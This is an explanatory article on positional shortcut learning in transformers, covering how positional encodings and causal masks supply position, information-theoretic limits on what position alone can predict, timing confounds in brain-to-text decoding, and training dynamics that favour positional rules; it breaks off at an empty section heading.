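# Shortcut learning in sequence models: when transformers rely on position and ignore their inputs

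## Position, content and shortcuts in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as sentences, audio or recordings of brain activity. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. The network receives information about what each element of a sequence is (its content) and where it is (its position). Most tasks require both, but in some training sets position predicts the right answer so well that a model can score highly while making little use of content. The model then fails when the arrangement of the data changes. This failure is a form of shortcut learning, which researchers first studied mainly in image recognition.

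### Tokens, attention and training

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Models handle other inputs similarly. For example, a brain-to-text model turns each stretch of recorded signal into a vector and treats it like a token's embedding.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The network multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues' formula is

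Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

In the four-token sequence "dog bites man .", the query of the full stop might score 2 against "dog", 1 against "bites", 1 against "man" and 0 against itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, so the output at the full stop consists mostly of the value of "dog". A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A full model stacks many such layers, each with several parallel attention heads, and converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

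The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the data. For a single prediction it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9, and 8.3 for an even guess among 4,096 options. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in the network would raise or lower the average loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on fresh examples. Because the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, a given increase in that probability lowers the loss equally whether it comes from using an element's position or its content.

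### How position enters

Reordering the example to "man bites dog ." does not change the result of the calculation above. The full stop's query is compared with the same keys, each word keeps its score and weight, and the weighted sum is the same. Adding layers does not change this, because each layer produces the same vectors for both sentences, only in a different order. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) state more generally in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* that, without a positional encoding or a mask, the prediction of the next token is the same for every ordering of the tokens before the last one. Such a model has to give the same answer for "123+456=" and "321+546=", although the sums are 579 and 867.

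Vaswani and colleagues solved the problem by adding a vector for each position to the embedding of the token that stands there. This is absolute encoding. The position vectors can be ordinary weights that training adjusts, or they can come from a fixed formula. The sinusoidal version fills the even and odd entries of the vector with

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/D)) and PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/D))

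where D is the length of the embedding. The first entries swing quickly from one position to the next and the last ones very slowly, rather like the hands of a clock. The two versions gave nearly identical translation results.

Adding position vectors to token embeddings allows attention to depend on position regardless of content. If e is a token's embedding, p is its position vector and W is the combined query and key matrices, the score between positions m and n is (e_m + p_m)ᵀ W (e_n + p_n), which expands into four terms. One term compares the content of the two tokens, and another, p_mᵀ W p_n, compares their positions and has the same value whatever the tokens are. If training makes this second term large, position m attends to position n whatever token is there. The position vectors also enter the values, so later layers can compute an output from them directly.

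Relative encodings describe the distance between two tokens instead of the place of each. One simple scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows in proportion to the distance. The commoner choice today is rotary encoding, which Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call a core component of modern transformers across language, vision and 3D work. It treats two coordinates of a query as a point in the plane and turns that point through an angle mθ, where m is the query's position. It turns the key at position n through nθ. A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, so only the difference (m − n)θ survives. Kim, Min and Cho (2022), in *TransforMatcher*, state the requirement as

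⟨f_q(x_m, m), f_k(x_n, n)⟩ = g(x_m, x_n, m − n)

With rotary encoding, a query at position 7 and a key at position 4 get the same attention score as the same query at 107 and the same key at 104. Each head groups all its query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates different pairs at different rates, so the pairs respond to distance on several scales, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. The formulas in *Translution* (2025) show that the values are not rotated, so rotary encoding affects how much attention each token gets without adding position information to the values.

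### Position from the causal mask alone

Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The software sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns these into weights of zero. The mask stops a model from looking up the token it has to predict, but it also gives the model information about token order.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, uses the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c) to explain how these models can distinguish token order without positional encodings. In a one-layer model, c attends to the same set {a, b, c} in both sequences, so its output is the same. In a two-layer model, the first layer computes the vector for a from a alone and the vector for b from both a and b in the first sequence, and the reverse in the second. In the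 second layer, c therefore attends to different vectors in each sequence, and its output differs. Irie and colleagues had already trained language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without positional encodings in 2019, with good results, but later papers often presented the finding as new.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) measured how little performance models lose without positional encodings. They trained causal models with 1.3 billion parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. For comparison, they trained masked language models, which fill in blanks and let every token attend in both directions. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. The two columns come from different tasks, so perplexities are comparable only within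 a column.

| Positional encoding | Causal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Leaving out the position encoding raised the causal model's loss by about 0.004 nats per token compared with learned position vectors, but made the masked model perform very badly. To test whether the causal model had recovered position, Haviv and colleagues froze it and trained a small separate network, a probe, to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, using only the model's internal vectors. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it found usable position information within four layers, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. The model also used this information. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before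 a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conjectured that attention under a causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed that the similarity between neighbouring vectors carries position information instead. Under the causal mask, the output at position 5 mixes five tokens, four of which also went into the output at position 4. The output at position 100 has much less in common with either. In the simplest case, where attention weights are equal and token vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions j and k (j before k) is √(j/k), which gives 0.89 for positions 4 and 5 and 0.20 for positions 4 and 100.

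Zuo and colleagues scored real networks by how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had a vector more similar to the current token's. A score of about 0.5 means no pattern. On four synthetic tasks that included addition and reversing a string of digits, the raw embeddings scored close to 0.5. After one causal layer, trained networks scored 0.80 to 0.95 and untrained ones 0.97 or more, so the pattern comes from the causal mask and needs no learning. Chi and colleagues had earlier proposed that the variance of the vectors encodes position, because it shrinks as more tokens enter the average. In the trained networks that signal was less reliable, and in the last layer of one network its order was reversed. Zuo and colleagues do not think that either signal fully explains how these models reach perfect scores on tasks that depend on position. Their main networks were small, with six layers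 and about 10 million parameters.

The causal mask probably provides coarser position information than a real encoding. The models in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) were trained on data that strongly favoured certain positions. Those with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned the preference at both ends of the sequence, while those with only the mask learned it only at the beginning. Haviv and colleagues' probe was also accurate near the start and less precise further on. The √(j/k) rule is consistent with this, since it gives positions 99 and 100 a similarity of 0.995, which makes them hard to distinguish. But a causal model with no encoding, or only a relative one, may still have information about absolute position, so removing the encoding may not eliminate a positional shortcut.

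### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. They arrange the possible rules in nested groups. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also fit new data from the same distribution, and only some of those still work on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut fails only on the out-of-distribution data, while the intended rule works on all three.

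In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the objects could appear elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data indicated that the experimenters wanted the network to use shape. The network could learn location because it was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Transformers also share weights across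 positions, but their encodings and masks reintroduce information about position.

A positional shortcut is a rule that lowers the training loss by using an element's position instead of the content the task was meant to require. These shortcuts take several forms, which need different tests and remedies.

### Position-only prediction, reading by location and timing leaks

In **position-only prediction**, the extreme case, the output depends on position and not on the input at all. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a language model split into two blocks, the first of which was trained with its own loss. In one variant this loss was contrastive, so the block had to pick out the vector that the model would produce at a future position from among vectors at other positions in the same text. Because every candidate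 came from a different position, the block could pick the right one from position alone. The contrastive loss fell as low as 0.09 nats, against 8.3 for guessing, but the loss on next-token prediction stalled near 7.25, compared with about 2.9 when the first block also trained on that task. The researchers called the resulting block a "content-free position encoder". The model used the Llama design, which has rotary encoding and no absolute position vectors, so the causal mask presumably helped to supply the absolute position.

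Position may also account for only part of a model's score. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) measure that part in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, where a model predicts words from electrical brain signals. They replace every signal with the same placeholder and check how much accuracy remains.

**Reading by location** still uses the input, because the model selects a token by its position but its output depends on that token's content. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. If the trigger is #, the correct output for "p q # A r s #" is A. In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer was always at position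 (T + 1)/2 in an input of length T, here the fourth of seven. A model that copies the token at that position gets every training example right, and if B replaces A, it correctly outputs B. But given "p # A q r s #", it copies the fourth token and outputs q. An induction head, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier trigger by its identity and copies the token after it, still outputs A.

A **timing leak** can occur even in a model with no positional encoding, because the inputs themselves contain timing information. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found one in a widely used method for decoding heard words from magnetic recordings of the brain. The method cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and feeds all the windows of a sentence to a transformer together. Words follow one another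 much faster than that, so neighbouring windows overlap. If the second word begins 0.3 seconds after the first, the second window repeats most of the first, shifted by 0.3 seconds, and matching the two reveals roughly how long the first word lasted. Duration alone narrows down the candidates, since many words take longer to say than short ones like "the". When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with a synthetic signal unrelated to the speech and cut it at the same moments, the decoder reached 22.0% accuracy, compared with 22.3% on real brain data.

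All three differ from position bias, in which a model reads the content but gives more weight to text near the beginning or the end. They also differ from the "shortcuts" in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which are valid ways of carrying out a long step-by-step computation in far fewer layers than it has steps. Partly learned versions of these shortcuts can also fail on unfamiliar data.

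## How much loss position alone can remove

Position lowers the loss whenever different positions tend to have different targets, and information theory gives the exact size of the saving. Let Y be the target, T the position and X the input. Suppose the targets have true probabilities p(y), and a model outputs the same probabilities q(y) for every example. Its average cross-entropy loss, the −ln p loss used in training, is

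−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(Y) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) measures how unpredictable the target is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting probabilities q instead of the true probabilities p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best constant prediction is therefore the overall frequency of each target, and its average loss is H(Y).

By the same reasoning, the best position-only prediction outputs the target frequencies at each position. Its loss is H(Y|T), the average of the entropies at the individual positions. A model that makes the best use of both position and input has a loss of H(Y|X,T). *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives a short proof that the lowest possible cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy, whatever variable the model conditions on.

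Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, worked out what each extra piece of information is worth. They wanted to choose which feature to measure next, for example which laboratory test to run on a patient. They proved that a new feature lowers the best achievable loss by its conditional mutual information with the target, given what the model already has. With position as the information already available, this gives

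- saving from position: H(Y) − H(Y|T) = I(Y;T)
- further saving from the input: H(Y|T) − H(Y|X,T) = I(Y;X|T)

### A four-position example

Suppose each sequence has four binary labels, which are 1 with probability 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 at successive positions. Half of all labels are 1 on average, so the best constant prediction is 0.5, with a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats per label. A model that uses only position predicts 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for every sequence. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 on the 90% of labels that take the likelier value for their position and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 on the rest, which averages 0.325. Position alone therefore reduces the loss by 0.368 nats per label.

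If the model also receives a noisy input, and the two together can lower the loss only to 0.25 nats, the input accounts for a further reduction of 0.075 nats, about a fifth of the reduction from position alone. A sensor that reads the label correctly 80.5% of the time, with errors unrelated to position, has this effect.

| Information used | Lowest loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% |
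| Sensor only | 0.49 | 80.5% |
| Position only | 0.325 | 90% |
| Position and sensor | 0.25 | 90% |

Accuracy is the same in the last two rows. If the sensor reads 0 at the first position, the probability that the label is 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.69, but 1 is still the better guess. The sensor affects how confident the model should be but never which label it should choose, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy could not distinguish a model that ignored the sensor from one that used it perfectly.

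The sensor reduces the loss by 0.20 nats by itself but by only 0.075 once position is known, because the two partly provide the same information. *Breaking Free from MMI* notes that a second variable can become more or less useful once the first is available. For example, the label could equal a perfect sensor reading at odd positions and its opposite at even ones, with both readings equally common. Position and sensor together would then reduce the loss to zero, but neither would reduce it alone, so the task would have no position-only shortcut.

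In the original example, the loss curve of a position-only model looks like successful learning. The loss starts near 0.693 and levels off at 0.325, by which point the model has achieved 83% of the possible reduction without using the sensor. The loss also falls on held-out data, as long as the labels follow the same pattern. The plateau looks normal too, because researchers expect the loss on noisy data to level off above zero and rarely know the lowest value it could reach.

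### Squared error and recordings aligned to an event

Models that predict a continuous quantity, such as a voltage or the speed of a hand, often train on squared error. The best prediction is then an average, and variance takes the place of entropy. A constant guess at the overall mean costs Var(Y). A model that outputs the mean for each position costs only the variance that remains within positions, because

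Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|T]) + E[Var(Y|T)]

The first term on the right is the variance between positions, and predicting each position's mean removes all of it. Gadgil and colleagues proved that adding an input similarly lowers the squared error by the variance of the new predictions around the earlier one.

In recordings aligned to a stimulus, position means time since the stimulus. Suppose a decoder must predict hand speed from brain signals at four moments after a "go" signal, and the average speeds at those moments are 10, 50, 50 and 10 cm/s. The variance between these averages is 400. If individual reaches vary around them with a variance of 100, the total variance is 500. A model that doesn't use the brain signals and outputs the average speed for each moment then removes 80% of the squared error, and its predictions still look like a realistic movement.

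A model that uses only position can do well on common scores, because they compare it with a constant guess. R², for example, is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of the overall mean, so the average reach above would score 0.8. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021) scores predictions of neurons' firing in bits per spike, which measures improvement over a flat mean firing rate. If a neuron reliably fires at 10 spikes per second for the first half of every trial and 30 for the second, a model that outputs those two rates scores about 0.19 bits per spike without any information about the individual trial.

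A high correlation can be even easier to achieve, because correlation ignores errors of scale. Antelis, Montesano and colleagues (2013), in *On the Usage of Linear Regression Models to Reconstruct Limb Kinematics*, recorded scalp EEG while seven people reached for eight targets. They decoded hand velocity with a linear model and obtained correlations similar to those in earlier studies, but these were no better than when they paired the velocities with EEG from the wrong trials or with synthetic EEG. They attributed this to the smooth, wave-like velocity profile of a reach, which a slow signal can partly match even if it contains no information about the movement.

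The same problem affects encoding models, which predict brain activity from text. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made while five people read 52 eight-word sentences. Nine numbers that encoded only a word's place in its sentence predicted the recordings 90.8% as well as the internal vectors of GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Position also accounted for 81.6% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. The researchers who collected the data linked the positional signal to the way readers build up the meaning of a sentence, so it is not necessarily an artefact. But a model can predict most of it without information about which words the person read.

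In brain scans, some of the positional signal probably comes from the measurement. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that responses in some parts of the brain drift over the first minute of a scan, possibly because the scanner's magnetisation is still settling or the brain is adapting. The encoding models weren't given the scan time directly, but they received up to 512 tokens of preceding text, so an input with only 64 tokens had to come from the 64th token of the story. This inflated measured performance by up to 20%, mostly in areas that handle low-level sound, so the researchers excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) found a similar drift in story-listening data, with abnormally high responses at the start of a scan and abnormally low ones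 at the end. Features that encoded only a word's position in the story scored about 0.090, higher than a strong baseline built on GPT-2 XL.

### Conditions that make the problem severe

Almost any ordered data contains some positional information. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) argues that virtually every real corpus does. Its example is that the first word of an English sentence is usually a capitalised noun or determiner, while the second is often a verb or adjective. But the amount varies enormously. If a training set consists of long documents cut at arbitrary points, the 300th token is about as likely to be a noun as the 301st, and I(Y;T) is close to zero. I(Y;T) is large when every sequence has the same layout or starts at the same event, as with the eight-word sentences and the reaches.

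The risk from alignment is greatest when researchers divide the data at the behaviour they want to predict. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization*, decoded the behaviour of mice from recordings of individual neurons, dividing each trial at the stimulus and at the animal's first movement. Two of their targets, whether the mouse moved and how quickly it reacted, depend on the time of that first movement, so they ran a control that used the event time and no neural data. The control scored 0.91 on movement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and an R² of 0.44 on reaction time, compared with 0.565 and 0.402 for the full neural model. When Bae and Cha moved the divisions to times unrelated to the movement, the control dropped to chance but the neural model kept about a third of its movement score, so at least that part came from neural activity.

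Targets that drift with position have a similar effect even when the content differs between sequences. Marquardt and colleagues tested two kinds of target for a decoder that had to match each EEG signal to the right word among 512 presentations from the same stretch of text. One target was the word's input embedding in a language model, which depends only on the word. The other came from the model's 20th layer and also reflected all the preceding text, so it changed systematically over a run of about 600 words. With a transformer and the drifting targets, the decoder beat a shuffled baseline by 7.8 percentage points, and position alone accounted for 2.7 of those points. With the word-only targets, it beat the baseline by 6.2 points, and position accounted for 0.0 of them, although the transformer had the same position vectors.

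Position matters more relative to the input when the input is weak or noisy. In the four-position example, position alone lowers the loss by 0.368 nats. Adding a sensor that is right 95% of the time lowers it by a further 0.21 nats, but adding one that is right 60% of the time lowers it by only 0.007 more, about one-fiftieth of the reduction from position.

Like noise, a shortage of data can increase position's share of the improvement, because a model needs many examples to extract a faint signal but few to learn an average for each position. When Marquardt and colleagues used a tenth of their training runs, position accounted for 2.4 of the 6.2 points of improvement, or 39%. When they used all the runs, about 49 hours of recording before the validation data were set aside, it accounted for 3.7 of 15.0 points, or 25%. They trained only one model at each data size, and on one person's EEG,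 so the exact shares are uncertain, but the EEG accounted for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained by adding data.

Contrastive losses follow the same logic, except that the choice of negatives determines how much position is worth.

### An ignored input and an uninformative one

Suppose that a model trained on the four-position task levels off at 0.325 nats. The sensor may be broken, in which case I(Y;X|T) is zero and no model could do better. Or the sensor may work and the model may ignore it. Gadgil and colleagues split the loss of an imperfect predictor in a way that shows why the number is the same:

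loss = H(Y|X,T) + average KL divergence from the best prediction

With a broken sensor, the two terms are 0.325 and 0. With a working sensor that the model ignores, they are 0.25 and 0.075. Training shows only their sum, which is 0.325 in both cases. Better training could help in the second case, but the first requires a better sensor.

A loss reliably below H(Y|T) on new data shows that the model uses its input, because predictions from position alone cannot average a lower loss than H(Y|T). A higher loss does not show that the model ignores its input. A model that relied entirely on the working sensor would have a loss of 0.49, higher than that of the model that ignored the sensor. Researchers also have to estimate H(Y|T), usually by training or evaluating a model with the input removed.

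There is also an intermediate case, in which the input contains the information but the model cannot extract it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document, which has exactly the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version but is useless to a reader without the key. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family V of models. H_V(Y|B) is the lowest loss that any model in the family can reach from a baseline B, and the usable contribution of X is

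H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X)

Hewitt and colleagues estimate the most that a particular kind of network could gain from an input X beyond a baseline, which here would be position. They train one model on the baseline with a block of zeros in place of X, train another on the baseline with X, and subtract the scores. They applied the method to simple linear classifiers, for which training comes close to the best solution, but there is no guarantee that it will for a large transformer. If training settles on a solution that uses only position, the estimated contribution of X is zero, even when the same network with different weights could use X well.

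## Why training may settle on position first

Gradient descent starts from random weights and follows the local slope of the loss, so a rule that lowers the loss quickly at the start has an advantage over a slower rule that would eventually lower it further. Positional rules often lower the loss quickly. When data are scarce, a positional rule can even fit the training set best, and then an optimiser that always found the lowest training loss would arrive at it too.

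### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut feature did so at most that often. They multiplied each number by its own scale factor and its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then added the two resulting vectors to form the input. Giving the shortcut a larger scale factor made it more available without making it more predictive.

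When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied too heavily on the shortcut even if it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues compared this reliance with that of the best possible classifier, because some use of a correlated shortcut is justified. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, the excess reliance grew with the number of layers. It was also larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

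They derived a similar result mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. In a linear network, a feature's scale makes no difference. A network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale factor and μ is how far its average lies from zero in each class, in standard deviations. Features that are right 90% and 70% of the time have μ = 1.28 and 0.52, respectively, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker feature once its scale is more than about 2.4 times that of the stronger one. The theorem shows the direction of the bias but not much about its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

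Hermann and colleagues tested fully connected and image networks, so applying their account to position in transformers is an inference, though a plausible one. An absolute encoding adds the same vector at a given position in every example, while the relevant content may be faint or may require the network to match one token with another. A feature's availability and how well it predicts the label are also harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased.

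### Why a content rule can start slowly

The four-position example from the previous section shows how availability can affect the order of learning. Suppose the model's log-odds for label 1 are

b·t + w·s

where t is +1 at the first and third positions and −1 at the other two, s is +1 or −1 depending on the sensor reading, and the weights b and w both start at zero. Every prediction is then 0.5. The slope of the loss has size 0.40 for b and 0.305 for w, so the model starts learning from position and sensor together. This loss has no poor local minimum, and training reaches the best possible value, 0.25 nats.

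Now suppose the sensor signal has to pass through two layers, so w becomes the product u·v, and u and v both start at 0.01. The slope for u is v times the earlier value, or 0.003, about 130 times smaller than the slope for position. The model learns position first, and its loss levels off near 0.325. By then the positional rule has removed nearly two-thirds of the error signal that would have driven learning from the sensor. But u and v keep growing, each at a rate proportional to the other, and eventually the loss falls to 0.25. If the researcher stops training on the plateau, the model will ignore a working sensor.

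Transformers contain many such products, since a token's content affects the output only through queries, keys, values and later layers. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) proves that the order of learning matters in a shallow transformer trained to recognise a simple formal language. Updating attention once and then training the output layer fails for some target symbols, but training the output layer first, then attention, then the output layer again succeeds. Apparently, attention's gradient points in a useful direction only once the output layer can make some use of content. The proof assumes that the parts are trained separately, unlike in ordinary training, and a model with several heads may avoid the problem if some of its random output weights are useful from the start.

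### A solvable model of positional and semantic attention

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, worked out when a positional rule fits the training data better than one that uses meaning. Their sentences consist of two tokens, each a random vector of d numbers. The target output is a mixture of the tokens,

[(1 − ω) softmax(x q\* q\*ᵀ xᵀ / d) + ωA] x

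where x holds the two tokens, q\* is a hidden vector of weights and A is a fixed table. The first part is semantic, because the mixing depends on what the tokens are. The second is positional. In the main example, A always gives a token 60% of its own vector and 40% of the other. The number ω sets the balance, from purely semantic at 0 to purely positional at 1.

The model that has to learn this is a single attention layer,

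softmax((x + p) q qᵀ (x + p)ᵀ / d) (x + p)

where p holds fixed position vectors and q is the only part that training changes. Queries and keys share the same weights, and the values are the tokens themselves with their position vectors added.

Two numbers, which physicists call order parameters, summarise what the layer has learned. The first, θ, measures how well q lines up with the hidden vector q\*, and the second, m, measures how well q lines up with the position vectors. Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training loss. In one, the positional solution, θ is zero and m is not, so position influences the attention weights and the layer has learned nothing about q\*. In the other, the semantic solution, m is zero and θ is not. The positional solution is a form of reading by location, because the output still contains the tokens' content.

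Which minimum has the lower training loss depends on α, the number of training sentences divided by d. Over a sizeable range of ω, the positional solution has the lower loss when α is below a threshold α_c, and the semantic solution does when α is above it. The threshold rises with ω because the semantic part of a mostly positional target is harder to detect. An intuitive explanation for the threshold is that the model receives the position vectors with every input but has to estimate all d entries of q\* from noisy examples. With d = 1,000 and α = 0.5, it would have to estimate 1,000 numbers from 500 sentences.

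Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional baseline, a two-by-two table of mixing weights that is the same for every sentence. In the main example, attention using the positional solution did worse than this baseline on new data. Attention overtook the baseline only at a second threshold, α_l, which was at least as high as α_c in every setting they tried. An attention layer that settles on position may therefore not be a good positional model, because it has to express a simple table through a dot product and a softmax.

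The formulas are exact in the limit of large d if an algorithm used in the derivation converges. Cui and colleagues assume this convergence but do not prove it. The formulas agreed well with simulations at d = 1,000. In variants with correlated tokens or separate query and key weights, the transition still occurred but required more data.

This analysis describes the minima but not how training reaches them. In the main simulations, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent at the position vector or at the hidden answer q\*, which would be unknown in real training. When they started from random weights and used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, some runs reached each minimum and others reached neither. As d increased, runs reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one. So a model may end up with a positional rule either because it has too little data (below α_c)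 or because training fails to reach the better solution despite enough data (above α_c).

In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) studied how training proceeds in a closely related model that sees a fresh example at every step. The weights start at random, almost unrelated to either the hidden vector or the position vectors. The loss is nearly flat there, and most of the training time goes into escaping this region. The escape time depends on an exponent k, the order of the first term in the loss that gives the model a direction to follow. It grows as d when k is 1, as d log² d when k is 2, and as d^(k−1) when k is 3 or more. With d = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 48,000 steps for k = 2 and a billion for k = 4.

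Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that adding a positional encoding can lower k but never raise it, so position may speed up learning. But they count the model as having escaped when its weights align with the hidden vector, the position vectors or a mixture of both. A faster escape may therefore mean only that the model learns a positional rule sooner. They also found that gradient descent cannot always separate the hidden vector from the position vectors.

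### Plateaus in two-step tasks

In experiments from 2023, transformers trained for a long time without learning which part of their input mattered. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, trained small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Each image had four quadrants. The top left and bottom right each contained a handwritten 1 or 2, and the other two contained pictures of clothing. If the digits matched, the correct label was the garment at the top right. Otherwise, it was the one at the bottom left. The loss depended only on the garment label, so the network had to learn from that label alone that the digits mattered.

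The networks soon learned to classify clothing but chose between the two garments at random. Tasks in this family are designed so that choosing this way gives 40–55% accuracy. Training and validation loss then stayed flat, often for hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). In some runs accuracy suddenly jumped to nearly 90%, which the researchers called a Eureka-moment. Other runs showed no jump within 1,000 epochs. A convolutional network of similar size learned both steps at once.

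The stuck transformers still encoded the digits. Simple classifiers could identify each digit from the vectors in every layer, but they could not identify the correct garment. The networks had failed to compare the digits, and their attention went mostly to the clothing.

Softmax helps to explain why this lasted so long. If token j has attention weight a_j and value v_j, and o is the weighted sum of all the values, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

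a_j (v_j − o) · g

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to o. A token that receives little attention therefore also produces little pressure to change its score. All else being equal, a digit patch with a weight of 0.01 produces a fiftieth of the slope that it would at 0.5. In the first layer, Hoffmann and colleagues measured gradients for the query and key weights that were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights. The key gradients also came mostly from the clothing, so they improved recognition of the garments more than they moved attention to the digits.

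The researchers tested this explanation by changing the softmax. Standard attention divides the scores by √d, which was 8 in their networks. NormSoftmax, a method Jiang and colleagues had proposed earlier, divides them by their standard deviation when that is smaller than √d. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the resulting scores are 16 times larger than in standard attention, so small differences between tokens have a much greater effect on attention.

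| Method | Fixed positions: successful runs | Average epoch of jump | Varied positions: successful runs | Average epoch of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Scores divided by 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 | 191 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 | 228 |

NormSoftmax also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, succeeding in all 36 runs across different learning-rate schedules, compared with 4 of 36 for standard attention. Standard networks eventually escaped the plateau too, succeeding in all four runs with each schedule when Hoffmann and colleagues trained them for 3,000 epochs. In a language model trained on Wikipedia, NormSoftmax made a sudden improvement happen earlier, so the problem was not confined to the artificial images.

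During the plateau in these experiments, the model was guessing between two garments whose content it had read, so it was not relying on a positional shortcut. But the softmax formula would apply in the same way if a positional rule had already drawn attention away from the tokens that mattered. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) describes a similar delay in small programs. Attention first settled on symbols such as "=" and ";", and accuracy rose sharply when attention shifted to the variables used in the calculation.

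### When position helps the model learn content

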